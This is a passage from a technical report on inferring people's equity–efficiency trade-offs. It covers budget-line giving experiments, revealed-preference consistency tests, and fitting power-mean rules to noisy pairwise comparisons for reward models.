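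The direction of the change shows which concern is stronger. At a higher price, each unit spent on giving adds less to the total, which is a reason to spend less on it. But the other person also falls behind unless the judge spends more. If p is negative, the second concern is stronger and the share spent on giving rises with the price. If p is positive, the share falls, and if p is zero, the two effects cancel out and the share doesn't change. Fisman and his co-authors therefore call people with negative p equality-focused and people with positive p efficiency-focused.

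These labels are relative. The "efficiency-focused" judge with p = 1/2 is still averse to inequality, having chosen a total of 51 when keeping everything would have given 60. Only a judge with p = 1 gives up none of the total for equality.

The table also shows why one chosen point tells an analyst more than one pairwise choice. Suppose the judge picks (20, 10) from the whole line with a budget of 60 and a price of 4. The share is 2/3, and the only exponent p that produces it is −1. If the judge had only compared (20, 10) with (30, 7.5), choosing the first would have shown only that p is below about −0.33. By picking a point, the judge in effect compares it with every other point on the line. In practice the judge's hand and judgment are imprecise, so the analyst combines many lines and needs a model of the mistakes. The format also requires outcomes that vary continuously and that the judge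 can read as numbers, so it suits divisions of money, including those made by a language model, better than judgments of written replies.

Budget lines can distinguish between families of rules as well as between exponents. With two people and b = 1/3, the judge from the previous section who subtracts a penalty for gaps counts a unit for the poorer person twice as much as a unit for the richer one. At any price between 1/2 and 2, this judge divides exactly equally. Above 2, the judge keeps everything, and below 1/2 the judge gives everything away. These choices match maximin at moderate prices and the sum rule at extreme ones. Fitting a power mean to them would give some exponent in between and miss the jump between equal and all-or-nothing divisions. A power-mean judge with a moderate exponent changes the division gradually as the price changes, so choices that are neither equal nor at the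 ends of the line are evidence against the gap rule.

Choices on ordinary budget lines can't show whether a judge would destroy money to reduce a gap, as the gap rule implies when b is above 1. Andreoni and Miller tested this with 34 of their students. They fixed the number of points each person would get, for example 10 for the student and 130 for the partner, and let the student set the value of a point from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value made both people poorer and shrank the gap. Eight students lowered it at least once, but only one ever lowered it to zero. About 71% of the reductions came when the partner was well ahead. Because the students had a stake in the outcome, the reductions may reflect envy rather than a view about how to treat two strangers.

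### Self-interest and the trade-off

People who divide money between themselves and a stranger usually favor themselves. Let α be the separate weight on the judge's own payoff and 1 − α the weight on the other person's. Repeating the derivation with these weights gives

log(spending on other / spending on self) = [1/(1−p)] × log((1−α)/α) − [p/(1−p)] × log k.

On a graph with log k on the horizontal axis, this is a straight line whose slope depends only on p. Once p is known, the height of the line at k = 1 gives α. Two different prices are therefore enough to find p and α for an error-free judge, provided the judge gives something at both prices.

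For example, suppose two judges each spend a third of the budget on the other person when the price is 1. When the price rises to 4, the first spends half and the second a ninth. The first judge has p = −1 and α = 0.80, and the second has p = 1/2 and α of about 0.59. The two would look identical in the ordinary dictator game. Nor does α directly measure generosity, because the judges gave the same amount at a price of 1 despite having quite different values of α.

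The separation fails for people who keep everything. They spend nothing on the other person at any price, so there is no slope to measure and any exponent fits. For people who keep nearly everything, the exponent can be estimated, but not reliably. Inukai and colleagues simulated 52,800 sets of 50 choices from known parameters and tried to recover those parameters with their modified version of the formula. They recovered the weight well across most of the range, but the exponent was less stable, mainly when the simulated judge was close to selfish.

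The Berkeley data also support Inukai and colleagues' doubts about reading the exponent as a trade-off between equality and efficiency. They found two people there with similarly low exponents who behaved very differently. One divided the money almost equally whatever the price, and the other kept most of it whatever the price. Both gave up efficiency, but only the first did so for equality. These two are a weak example, because the original analysis excluded them for inconsistent choices. But a third person they discuss passed that screening and kept roughly four times as much as the other person got, so the objection stands. A negative exponent shows that someone keeps the ratio of payoffs fairly steady as prices change, and that ratio may be far from equal. It indicates concern for equality only when the judge treats both people about alike.

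### Dividing between two other people

Even a perfect estimate of p from these games describes only how someone trades their own money against a stranger's. The judges whose comparisons train a reward model usually have no stake in the outcomes. In *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits call trade-offs between oneself and others "preferences for altruism" and trade-offs among others "social preferences."

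Observing the second kind takes at least three people. In an experiment published by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in 2007, each participant divided tokens between themselves and two others, A and B, with a separate price for each person. The budget set is now a triangle in three dimensions. The analysis splits the decision into how much to keep and how to divide the rest between A and B. It assumes that this division depends only on the relative price of giving to A and to B, and not on how much the participant keeps. The derivation above then applies to each part, with a separate weight and exponent.

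The researchers fitted both exponents for 29 of the 65 participants. The two had the same sign for 25 of the 29, so people who favored efficiency at their own expense mostly favored it between strangers too. The match is far from exact, though, and one participant's exponent was −2.3 between self and others but 0.54 between the two others. Two-person games are therefore a fair guide to whether a group leans toward equality or efficiency, but they are a poor substitute for asking a particular judge about other people. An experimenter who isn't interested in the judge's own payoff can leave it out and have the judge divide money between two strangers along a single budget line.

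### Testing consistency

All of these estimates assume that a judge has a stable ranking of outcomes. Choices on budget lines can test this assumption without relying on any family of rules. In one of Andreoni and Miller's decisions, a judge has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed to a partner. In another, each token is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed. A judge might choose 50 points for self and 20 for the partner, written (50, 20), in the first decision and (20, 50) in the second.

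In the first decision, (20, 50) would have cost only 45 tokens. The judge could have bought it and spent the other 15 tokens making someone better off, so choosing (50, 20) implies that the judge prefers it to (20, 50). In the second decision, (50, 20) would also have cost only 45 tokens, so by the same reasoning the judge prefers (20, 50) to (50, 20). No ranking in which more money is better is consistent with both choices.

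The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to longer chains. If a judge's choices place A above B, directly or through other choices, the judge must never choose B when A cost less than the whole budget. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from budget lines satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. If such a function exists, there is also one that is continuous, concave and increasing in both payoffs.

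With 50 decisions, almost everyone will make at least one inconsistent choice, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they work out what else the judge could have afforded with smaller budgets, cutting every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains. In the example it is 45/60, or 0.75, because 45 tokens would just cover the rejected division, with nothing left over. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, and a score of 0.75 suggests that the judge wasted up to a quarter of the budget by choosing inconsistently.

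Only 18 of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students violated any of the consistency conditions, and just three scored below 0.95. But eight decisions are a lenient test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose points at random, 22% passed the eight-decision version without a violation. Fisman and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation with their 50 decisions, and all 25,000 random choosers failed, with an average score of 0.60. Only 12 of them scored above 0.90, compared with 54 of the 76 real participants, 41 of whom scored above 0.95, so most participants were clearly following some stable pattern.

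A high consistency score doesn't show what pattern the choices follow. Someone who always keeps everything is perfectly consistent, and in the Berkeley experiment all eight participants with no violations did this. A judge who follows the sum rule, maximin or the gap rule passes just as easily. The test also can't distinguish a concern for equality from curved utility.

Straight budget lines also cannot reveal whether a judge's utility function is concave. By Afriat's theorem, if any increasing function fits the choices, a concave one does too. A judge who prefers either extreme to a compromise would pick an end of the line, which a concave function could also explain. The 2007 article therefore includes a third experiment with step-shaped budget sets, where a judge whose preferences are not concave can make choices that no concave function explains.

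Consistency also lets an analyst learn about the shape of a judge's preferences without assuming a formula. If the judge chose division A when division B was available, every division that gives both people at least as much as A must also rank above B. Combining many such inferences puts bounds on the judge's indifference curves, the sets of divisions that the judge considers equally good. For one participant in the 2005 working paper, these bounds enclose a nearly straight line, as the sum rule implies, and for another, nearly a right angle, as maximin implies. For a third, they show a smooth curve between the two. That curve is better evidence for an intermediate rule than a fitted exponent, which would be intermediate even for someone who alternated between the extremes.

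### How exponents vary between people

The Berkeley participants differed widely. Twenty of the 76 were perfectly selfish, two followed the sum rule and two came close to maximin. Fisman and colleagues estimated exponents for 45 people, excluding those who kept nearly everything and those who scored below 0.80 for consistency. Twenty-two had exponents between 0.1 and 0.9, 14 had moderately negative exponents and five had exponents close to zero. The other four were the near-perfect followers of the sum rule and maximin. The group as a whole leaned toward efficiency.

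Students at a selective university are a narrow sample. For the 2016 study, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv put the same 50-decision task online for 1,002 members of the American Life Panel, a survey panel of American adults, and matched each of them with another panel member. The median exponent was −0.18. About 8.5% of the participants equalized payoffs at every price, and only two people out of the thousand followed the sum rule. The researchers also sorted everyone by both parameters, counting people as giving equal weight if α was between 0.45 and 0.55 and as selfish if it was above 0.95:

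| Weight on own payoff | Equality-focused (p < 0) | Efficiency-focused (p > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| In between | 35.7% | 17.6% |
| Selfish | 10.5% | 5.6% |

In the sample, 58.4% of people were equality-focused, though an earlier version by Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv described the equality-focused and efficiency-focused groups as about equal in number. The 58.4% includes people who were both "selfish" and "equality-focused", a combination that illustrates Inukai and colleagues' objection. The people who most resemble a judge without a stake are those who gave both payoffs about equal weight, and 60% of them were efficiency-focused.

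That reversal has a weakness too. The weight α has little effect on choices near maximin, so its estimate can be far from one half for someone who splits almost equally. The Berkeley participant closest to maximin had an exponent of −5.4 and an estimated α of 0.66. Together, these imply keeping only about 11% more than the other person got at a price of 1, yet this person would count as "in between" by the panel study's cutoffs. Some of the strongest egalitarians may therefore be missing from the top row, so we can't tell from the table which way impartial Americans lean.

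Age, sex, income, education and similar characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in the exponents, so a judge's demographic group is a poor substitute for data on the judge. Women were more equality-focused than men, while participants under 38 and those with low incomes were more efficiency-focused. *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same two-part measurement to a longer period of social and economic upheaval.

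According to Boston University, a 2015 study with the same game found that Yale Law School students favored efficiency over equality by about four to one, compared with three to two among Berkeley undergraduates and an even split among American adults. The exponents also predicted the law students' careers. The more efficiency-focused students were more likely to go into corporate law, and the more equality-focused ones were more likely to work for nonprofits.

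Part of the difference may come from teaching. Yale randomly assigns new law students to instructors, some of whom approach contracts and torts through economics while others draw on philosophy or history. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, tested 67 of these students, some of them more than two years after the courses. Those with economics instructors focused more on efficiency and were more selfish than those with instructors from the humanities. Because the students did not choose their instructors, this is stronger evidence than the previous section's comparison of economics students with others. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a few months of instruction can change a person's distribution rule.

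The link with voting is weaker than the link with careers. Among 766 panel members who voted for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012, efficiency-focused people were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have chosen Obama, the candidate more favorable to redistribution. This estimate compares people in the same state with similar demographics. Without comparing people within states, the difference was 4.5 points and not statistically significant, and without any adjustment the relationship was not significant either. Fisman and colleagues attribute this to groups such as Black and low-income Americans, who were more efficiency-focused in the experiment but tended to vote for Democrats. The weight people placed on their own payoff did not predict their vote.

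Distribution rules may also shift with economic conditions. *How Did the Great Recession Impact Social Preferences?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2013) compared the Berkeley participants of 2004 with students who did nearly the same task in 2011, when the economy was still weak. The average share of tokens that participants kept rose from 79% to 87%, and the exponents shifted toward efficiency. In another version, where each participant started with 100 tokens and every decision involved a loss for at least one person, participants kept 91%.

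The increase in selfishness is easier to trust than the shift in exponents. The researchers had to leave out the most selfish participants when they compared exponents, and there were more of them after the crash. If the people who became selfish had mostly been equality-focused before, the remaining group would look more efficiency-focused even if nobody in it had changed. Selfish participants also make consistency scores harder to interpret. The average score rose from 0.90 to 0.94 after the crash, but people who keep everything never contradict themselves, so the average can rise just because more people have stopped giving.

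## Fitting a rule to one judge's comparisons

Most data for reward models come from judges choosing between two outcomes. Each choice compares only those two, whereas picking a point on a budget line compares it with every other point on the line. The analyst can still find the exponent by choosing pairs that bound it from above and below. Mistakes by the judge make this harder, so it helps to begin with a judge who makes none.

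### Narrowing the range

Suppose the judge weights two recipients equally and follows a power mean. The power mean of (10, 2) rises with p and reaches 5 when p is about 0.35, so a judge who chooses (5, 5) over (10, 2) has an exponent below 0.35. It equals 4 when p is about −0.35, so a judge who chooses (10, 2) over (4, 4) has an exponent above −0.35. Three more questions narrow the range further:

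| Equal split offered against (10, 2) | Choice | Range left for p |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | equal split | below 0.35 |
| (4, 4) | (10, 2) | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | (10, 2) | 0.02 to 0.35 |
| (4.75, 4.75) | equal split | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| (4.6, 4.6) | (10, 2) | 0.09 to 0.19 |

Each of the last three answers removes roughly half of the remaining exponents, because the analyst chose questions on which those exponents disagree. The analyst learns nothing from pairs far from indifference. After the first two answers, for example, every remaining exponent ranks (6, 6) above (10, 2) and (10, 2) above (3, 3), so the analyst could have filled in those answers without asking.

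Distinguishing between strongly negative exponents requires comparisons that turn on smaller differences. The outcome (10, 2) is worth 3.33 at p = −1, but it is worth between 2 and 2.30 at every exponent below −5, so a judge who is slightly careless about small amounts will make those exponents hard to tell apart.

Equal weights are also an assumption. A judge who chooses (5, 5) over (10, 2) might follow a weighted sum and care less about the first recipient, since any weight below 0.375 on that person gives the same choice. Swapping the payoffs tests this, because a judge using a weighted sum would choose (5, 5) over (2, 10) only with a weight above 0.625 on the first recipient. No weight meets both conditions, so a judge who chooses the equal split both times must be averse to inequality.

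With three or more recipients, one answer can leave two separate ranges of possible exponents. Consider (2, 2, 10) and (1.8, 6, 6). The first has the higher total, 14 against 13.8, and the higher minimum, so a judge following either the sum rule or maximin would choose it. The second scores higher under the product rule, 64.8 against 40, and under every exponent between about −6.6 and 0.92. A judge who chooses (2, 2, 10) is therefore either very close to the sum rule or close to maximin, and it takes another question to find out which.

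### How many comparisons are enough

Pardeshi and colleagues study the case where the analyst cannot choose the questions. Their motivating example is the record of decisions that American health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools or restaurants. Each decision gave different people different utilities, and the analyst wants to find the power mean that best explains the record. The analyst knows the utilities but not the exponent p, and may or may not know the weights.

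The task would be easy if the officials also reported a numerical welfare value for each decision. If an official said that (10, 2) is as good as 3.33 for everyone, the analyst could infer that p is −1. A comparison shows only which side of a threshold p is on, and with many recipients there can be many thresholds. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, with d equally weighted recipients, the ranking of a single pair can flip up to d − 1 times as p varies. The ranking in the three-recipient example above flips twice.

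This limit on flips explains why the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of recipients. With 14 pairs of outcomes for a thousand equally weighted recipients, each ranking flips at most 999 times as p runs over its whole range. The 14 answers therefore change at most 13,986 times and form at most 13,987 different patterns, fewer than the 16,384 that 14 yes-or-no answers could form. Since no power mean can produce the remaining patterns, data can rule out the whole family. Doubling the number of recipients adds only about one to the number of pairs needed to guarantee that some pattern is impossible.

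The guarantee itself concerns errors on new pairs from the same source. If the weights are known, then with probability 1 − δ the fitted rule's error rate after n comparisons exceeds that of the best power mean by at most

16 × √( [2(log₂ d + 1) × log(n + 1) + log(8/δ)] / n ).

By this formula, a 95% guarantee of coming within ten percentage points takes about 1.6 million comparisons for two recipients and about 9 million for a thousand. These numbers are large because the bound has to hold for any source of pairs, including a very unhelpful one, and they are not estimates of how much data a real study needs. They do show how the requirement scales, since 500 times as many recipients require less than six times as many comparisons. When the weights are unknown, the requirement grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of recipients, and the same guarantee for a thousand recipients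 takes about 50 billion comparisons.

A low error rate also doesn't mean that the analyst has found p. Suppose the judge is asked to compare (10, 2) only with (4, 4) and (5, 5). Judges with p = −0.3 and p = 0.3 give the same answers, so a fitted exponent of 0.3 predicts all of the first judge's answers despite having the wrong sign. That judge would spend a larger share of a budget on giving as the price of giving rose, but the fitted rule predicts a smaller share.

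Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove a sharper version of this for utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features. Rank-weighted rules have this form once the payoffs are sorted. With error-free answers to randomly drawn pairs, an analyst can efficiently learn to predict further answers, but those answers may not reveal the weights. If one option in every pair is better on all features, all judges with nonnegative weights answer alike, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Ge and colleagues show that an analyst who can choose the pairs can recover the weights by a binary search on one dimension at a time, much like the search in the table. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features.

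### Allowing for mistakes

Real judges sometimes choose the outcome they like less. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that every answer has the same chance ρ of being wrong. Pardeshi and colleagues show that their data requirement then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 if a quarter of the answers are wrong and 25 if 40% are.

It is more realistic to expect mistakes mainly when two outcomes are about equally good. In Pardeshi and colleagues' second model, the judge chooses outcome u over outcome v with probability

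P(u over v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × [log M(u; p) − log M(v; p)])).

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the strength of an outcome is its power mean raised to the power τ. A judge with τ = 0 chooses at random, and a larger τ means fewer mistakes. With p = −1, the judge values (10, 2) at 3.33 and (5, 5) at 5, and so chooses (5, 5) 60% of the time when τ is 1, 88% when τ is 5 and 98% when τ is 10. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes none of these probabilities.

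Mistakes are most likely on the most useful questions, those that split the remaining range in half, because the judge is nearly indifferent between the two outcomes. Even quite a careful judge, with p = 0 and τ = 10, takes the worse of (10, 2) and (4.6, 4.6) 43% of the time. The analyst would need about 200 repetitions to be reasonably sure which side of one half the true rate is on. Using outcomes with a wider gap between the payoffs helps. Near p = 0, the log power mean of (50, 1) is almost six times as sensitive to p as that of (10, 2), so if τ stays the same, an answer about it carries roughly 35 times as much information. Widening the gap does little for an exponent of −5, because the power mean is already close to the smaller payoff.

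Mistakes also help the analyst estimate p. If a judge who makes no errors picks (5, 5) over (10, 2), the analyst learns only that p is below 0.35. But if the analyst knows that τ is 1 and the judge picks (5, 5) in 60% of many repetitions, then p must be −1. Ge and colleagues make the same point about their weights. With a fully specified noise model, the analyst can infer the size of a preference from how often the judge expresses it.

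The difficulty is that nobody knows τ in advance. The 60% also fits a judge with p = 0 and τ = 3.6, or one with p = −5 and τ = 0.52. A second pair separates some of these. Offered (10, 2) and (4, 4), the three judges choose (10, 2) with the following probabilities:

| Judge | (5, 5) over (10, 2) | (10, 2) over (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0, τ = 3.6 | 60% | 60% |
| p = −1, τ = 1 | 60% | 45% |
| p = −5, τ = 0.52 | 60% | 43% |

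The first judge is easy to distinguish from the other two, but the analyst would need more than a thousand answers to tell the second from the third. The analyst can do better by finding the equal split at which the judge chooses each outcome half the time. That split is 3.33 each for p = −1 and 2.30 each for p = −5, whatever τ is.

### Fitting the exponent in practice

An analyst with a fixed data set searches for the values of p, τ and the weights that make the observed answers most likely. A step-by-step search from an initial guess can fail, because the ranking of a pair may flip several times as p changes. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six recipients and two pairs. Only values of p above 6 rank both pairs correctly, but a step-by-step search can get stuck between 3 and 4. They therefore try 71 values of p, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1, and fit the weights and τ separately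 for each. This takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. The grid stops at −3.5, so it would fail for a judge close to maximin.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on data from WeBuildAI, which had modeled the preferences of donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations about where food donations should go. The models use eight features, including travel time, local poverty and the time since an organization's last donation. They took the utilities of 18 stakeholders for hundreds of possible destinations and simulated a judge who combines the 18 utilities by a power mean with randomly chosen weights. In this report's terms, the stakeholders are the recipients. Because the judge is simulated, the test can show whether the search finds a rule the judge follows, but not whether any person follows such a rule.

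With p = −1.62 and ten noisy comparisons per destination in the training data, the fitted rule predicted error-free answers more accurately as the data grew. When the simulated judge made many mistakes, the rule predicted the judge's underlying ranking much better than it predicted the judge's actual answers, so the method was filtering out noise rather than copying it. In a separate simulation with p = 0.9 and known weights, only 71% of the training answers were correct on average, yet the fitted rules ranked more than 93% of new pairs correctly.

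Estimating the exponent p was harder than making accurate predictions. The estimates varied more when the simulated judge compared options than when it reported welfare values. They were more consistent when the true exponent was 1.62, which describes a rule that favors unequal outcomes. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that a change in p affects the fit less when p is negative.

The asymmetry must come from how the utilities in the food-donation data are spread out, because the formula itself is symmetric. The power mean of some payoffs at −p is 1 divided by the power mean of their reciprocals at p, so for every set of questions that measures an exponent of 1.62 well, another measures −1.62 equally well. An analyst who can choose the payoffs could therefore reduce the asymmetry. The crowding near maximin would remain, and it matters more on the negative side because the exponents of the rules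 that people plausibly follow range from 1 downward without a limit.

Later work uses the family for other purposes. *Optimal Voting* (2026) evaluates voting rules by power means of voters' utilities, with p expressing the standard of fairness. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of fitting a judge. It simulates participants who compare two baskets of goods and rate the difference from 0 to 100, and its program chooses each new pair of baskets to reduce uncertainty about the participant's CES parameters as much as possible.

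Guo and colleagues also limit how much the baskets may change over the whole session, because abrupt changes between questions could confuse a real participant. Under the tighter limit, a program that planned one question ahead gained 7.03 on their measure of information, compared with 5.26 for one that considered only the current question. Planning three questions ahead gained 6.36, perhaps because errors in the program's approximations build up. The same formula would apply to recipients in place of goods, and the method also suits language models, which can answer long series of questions. But these gains may not carry over to two-way choices, because a judge who rates differences supplies more information than one who only chooses.

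### Two noise models for one ranking

Pardeshi and colleagues put the logarithm of the power mean into the logistic function. An economist might instead use the sum of x^p/p over the recipients, a standard form for utility functions. With equal weights and a nonzero p, the two formulas rank outcomes the same way, but they differ sharply when the judge makes mistakes.

Take (10, 2) and (5, 5) again, with τ = 1. At p = −1, the sum is −(0.1 + 0.5) = −0.6 for the first outcome and −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4 for the second. The difference of 0.2 gives (5, 5) a probability of 55%. At p = −5, the sums are about −0.0063 and −0.0001, and the probability is 50.2%. These are the probabilities of choosing (5, 5) for a wider range of exponents, where the entry for p = 0 under the sum uses logarithms, the limiting case:

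| Exponent p | Log power mean | Sum of x^p/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 56% |
| −1 | 60% | 55% |
| −2 | 64% | 52% |
| −5 | 69% | 50.2% |
| −10 | 70% | 50.0% |

Under the log power mean, more egalitarian judges choose the equal split more often. Under the sum, the probability of choosing it peaks at about 57% near p = −0.3 and then falls back toward one half as p falls further, so a judge close to maximin appears indifferent between the options. This happens because raising numbers above 1 to a large negative power makes them tiny. The difference between the two scores is then tiny too, and the logistic function depends on the size of that difference.

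An analyst who uses the sum can then no longer infer the exponent from the choices. For example, a judge who chooses (5, 5) 55% of the time fits both p = −1 and p of about 0.07. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) identified this problem in research on risk and time preferences. It calls a model monotone if the probability of choosing an option always falls as the preference parameter shifts in favor of the alternative. Standard random utility models can sharply violate this condition, and the paper warns that using them can create identification problems and bias the estimates.

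Their point about risk also applies here. For a person whose utility function is x^p/p, the sum of x^p/p for two recipients is twice the expected utility of an even gamble between the two payoffs, and the power mean is the sure amount that this person considers as good as the gamble. So the comparison in the table is also a comparison between a gamble and a sure 5, and the drift toward one half would make an extremely cautious investor look indifferent to risk.

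Fitting τ along with p does not really solve the problem. Setting τ to 127 would restore the 69% for a judge with p = −5. But if every payoff were halved, the difference between the sums would be 32 times as large, and the judge would almost never make a mistake. If every payoff were doubled, the judge would again choose (5, 5) 51% of the time. Stating the payoffs in a different currency would have the same effect.

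The log power mean avoids this. With two equally weighted recipients it is always monotone, meaning that the outcome with the larger ratio between its payoffs becomes less likely to be chosen as p falls. With three recipients, no sensible model can be monotone for a pair like (2, 2, 10) and (1.8, 6, 6), because the ranking flips twice as p falls. Another solution is a random parameter model, in which the judge has a slightly different p on each occasion and answers without error according to it. The probability of choosing (5, 5) over (10, 2) is then the probability that p is below 0.35 on that occasion, which rises as the judge's typical exponent falls. But such a judge would never choose (5, 5) over (6, 6), even by accident, so the analyst has to allow for slips separately.

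Choosing the right description of mistakes takes evidence as well as mathematics. The models predict different observable behavior, such as whether people make more mistakes when all the payoffs double. Without that evidence, the analyst can rely on the equal split that the judge accepts half the time, which is the same under the log power mean and the sum.

### How much better one outcome is

The link function turns a difference in scores into a choice probability. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that this function is logistic. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard result that, if the link is logistic with a known scale, the choice probabilities for all pairs determine every score up to a constant, because the analyst can convert each probability back into a difference in scores. The analyst can't do this conversion if the link function is unknown.

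Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show with a small example how much this can matter. A judge compares three outcomes and chooses the first over the second 70% of the time, the second over the third 80% of the time and the first over the third 90.3% of the time. Two sets of scores explain these figures:

| Link function | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
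| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Straight line that flattens when the difference exceeds 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Now suppose an AI system must choose between the second outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the first and a 39% chance of the third. By the logistic scores, the gamble is worth 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386, or about −0.02, so the system should take the certain outcome. By the other scores, the gamble is worth 0.005, so the system should take the gamble. The judge's choices fit both perfectly, and more comparisons of the same three outcomes would not help. (Wang and colleagues print the two chances the other way round, in which case both sets of scores favor the certain outcome.)

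A judge who never errs reveals even less. If the judge always prefers the first outcome to the second and the second to the third, scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than the middle outcome under the first set of scores but better under the second.

The example is less of a problem for someone who only wants the distribution rule, because both rows of the table rank the three outcomes in the same order and p depends only on that order. Fitting the wrong link function to limited data can still bias the estimate of p. But the analyst can find the equal split at which the judge is indifferent without knowing the link function, provided that an indifferent judge chooses each outcome half the time. The problem is more serious for a reward model, because the last step of RLHF uses the differences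 between scores, as does any method that adds up different judges' scores.

### Response times

In *Time Will Tell*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) propose using response times, which most data sets omit, as evidence about preferences. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close, so the time a judge takes gives some information about the size of the preference, even if nobody knows the link function.

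Response times can even correct the estimated direction of a preference. For example, a judge's opinion of (5, 5) and (10, 2) might vary from one occasion to another. On 40% of occasions (5, 5) seems better by 3 units, and on the other 60% (10, 2) seems better by 1 unit. The judge favors (5, 5) by 0.6 units on average but chooses (10, 2) more often. A logistic model would get the preference backward because it assumes the variation is symmetric.

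The judge chooses (5, 5) quickly and (10, 2) slowly, which shows that something is wrong. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer count how many times the judge has chosen each option by each point in time. If one option is at least level at every point and ahead at some, the judge prefers it on average, whatever the shape of the variation. Here (5, 5) leads at first and (10, 2) overtakes it later, so the data reveal no preference in either direction, which is a better and more cautious conclusion than the one suggested by the majority of choices.

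Decision times could also help with the judge who never errs. If this judge decides faster between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second, the lower gap is probably larger, which favors the scores 0.5, 0 and −1 over 1, 0 and −0.5. Decision times would not settle the main example of Wang and colleagues so easily, because the lower gap is larger in both rows of that table and the choice about the gamble depends on the exact ratio of the two gaps. To measure that ratio, the analyst would have to assume how decision time depends on the strength of preference, an assumption much like the link function.

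The method also needs response times that reflect the decision. This is plausible when the judge sees four numbers on a screen, although someone who always takes an equal split when there is one will be fast because they follow that rule. When the judge compares two long answers from a language model, most of the time goes into reading, and a slow choice may only mean that the texts were long.

### Judges without a stable rule

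All of these methods assume that the judge has an exponent and applies it with some error. The judge might instead make up an answer on the spot, and that answer might change with the wording of the question or the day.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of this in two data sets, PRISM, where people score language models' responses from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful prompts are on the same scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

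Some of the differences were large. On three occasions, one person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with an ordinary greeting, and gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

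Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes. The greeting gave people little to have an opinion about, so the scores may have been arbitrary. In other cases, people could reasonably see the question in more than one way. Someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The second problem seems more likely in choices between equity and efficiency, because both matter and a few words can bring either to mind.

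They also argue that the inconsistency is not ordinary noise. People who were more consistent rated the prompts in PluriHarms about 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the correlation between consistency and harm ratings could come partly from the upper limit of the scale rather than from unstable opinions, because someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Similarly, participants in the budget experiments who always kept everything passed every test of consistency.

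Ratings are also a harder test than choices, because a person may use the 0 to 100 scale differently on different days and still rank two outcomes the same way. In the Berkeley experiment, most participants made highly consistent choices about money over 50 decisions, but they made them all in one session with one display. The experiment therefore shows little about whether their exponents would be the same a month later or if the choices were worded differently.

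Asking about each pair twice is an easy way to check whether a judge follows a power mean with logistic noise. If p = −1 and τ = 5, the judge's two answers should differ about 21% of the time for (5, 5) against (10, 2), but only about 2% of the time for (8, 8) against (10, 2). A judge who reverses easy and hard choices equally often does not fit this model. To detect the effect of wording, the analyst has to repeat the pair in different words. For example, one version might describe (10, 2) as a gain of 8 for one person compared with 2 each, and another as a loss of 8 for the other person compared with 10 each.

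Suppose a judge chooses as if p were 0.5 under one wording and as if p were −1 under another, and half the questions use each. Offered (10, 2) or (4, 4), the judge picks (10, 2) under the first wording and (4, 4) under the second. An analyst who ignores the wording sees each option chosen half the time and concludes that p is about −0.35, an exponent the judge never uses. The analyst can detect the mistake by varying the size of the equal split. A judge with one exponent and logistic noise would choose the equal split gradually more often as it grows. This judge chooses it exactly 50% of the time when it gives each person between 3.33 and 5.24, never below that range, and always above it. Two people with different exponents, each answering half the questions, would produce the same pattern, so the analyst needs to know who gave each answer and which wording they saw.

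## Recovering a mixture of rules when judges disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people. If those people follow different distribution rules, the analyst has to recover a mixture, meaning the rules in use and the share of people who follow each. Experiments on fairness suggest that such mixtures are typical.

### Evidence that people follow different rules

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) studied how people divide money they have earned. They gave 96 business students in Norway 300 kroner each (about 50 dollars) to invest in two games. Students were randomly assigned to have their investments either doubled or quadrupled. In each game, students were then paired, and each proposed a division of the pair's joint income.

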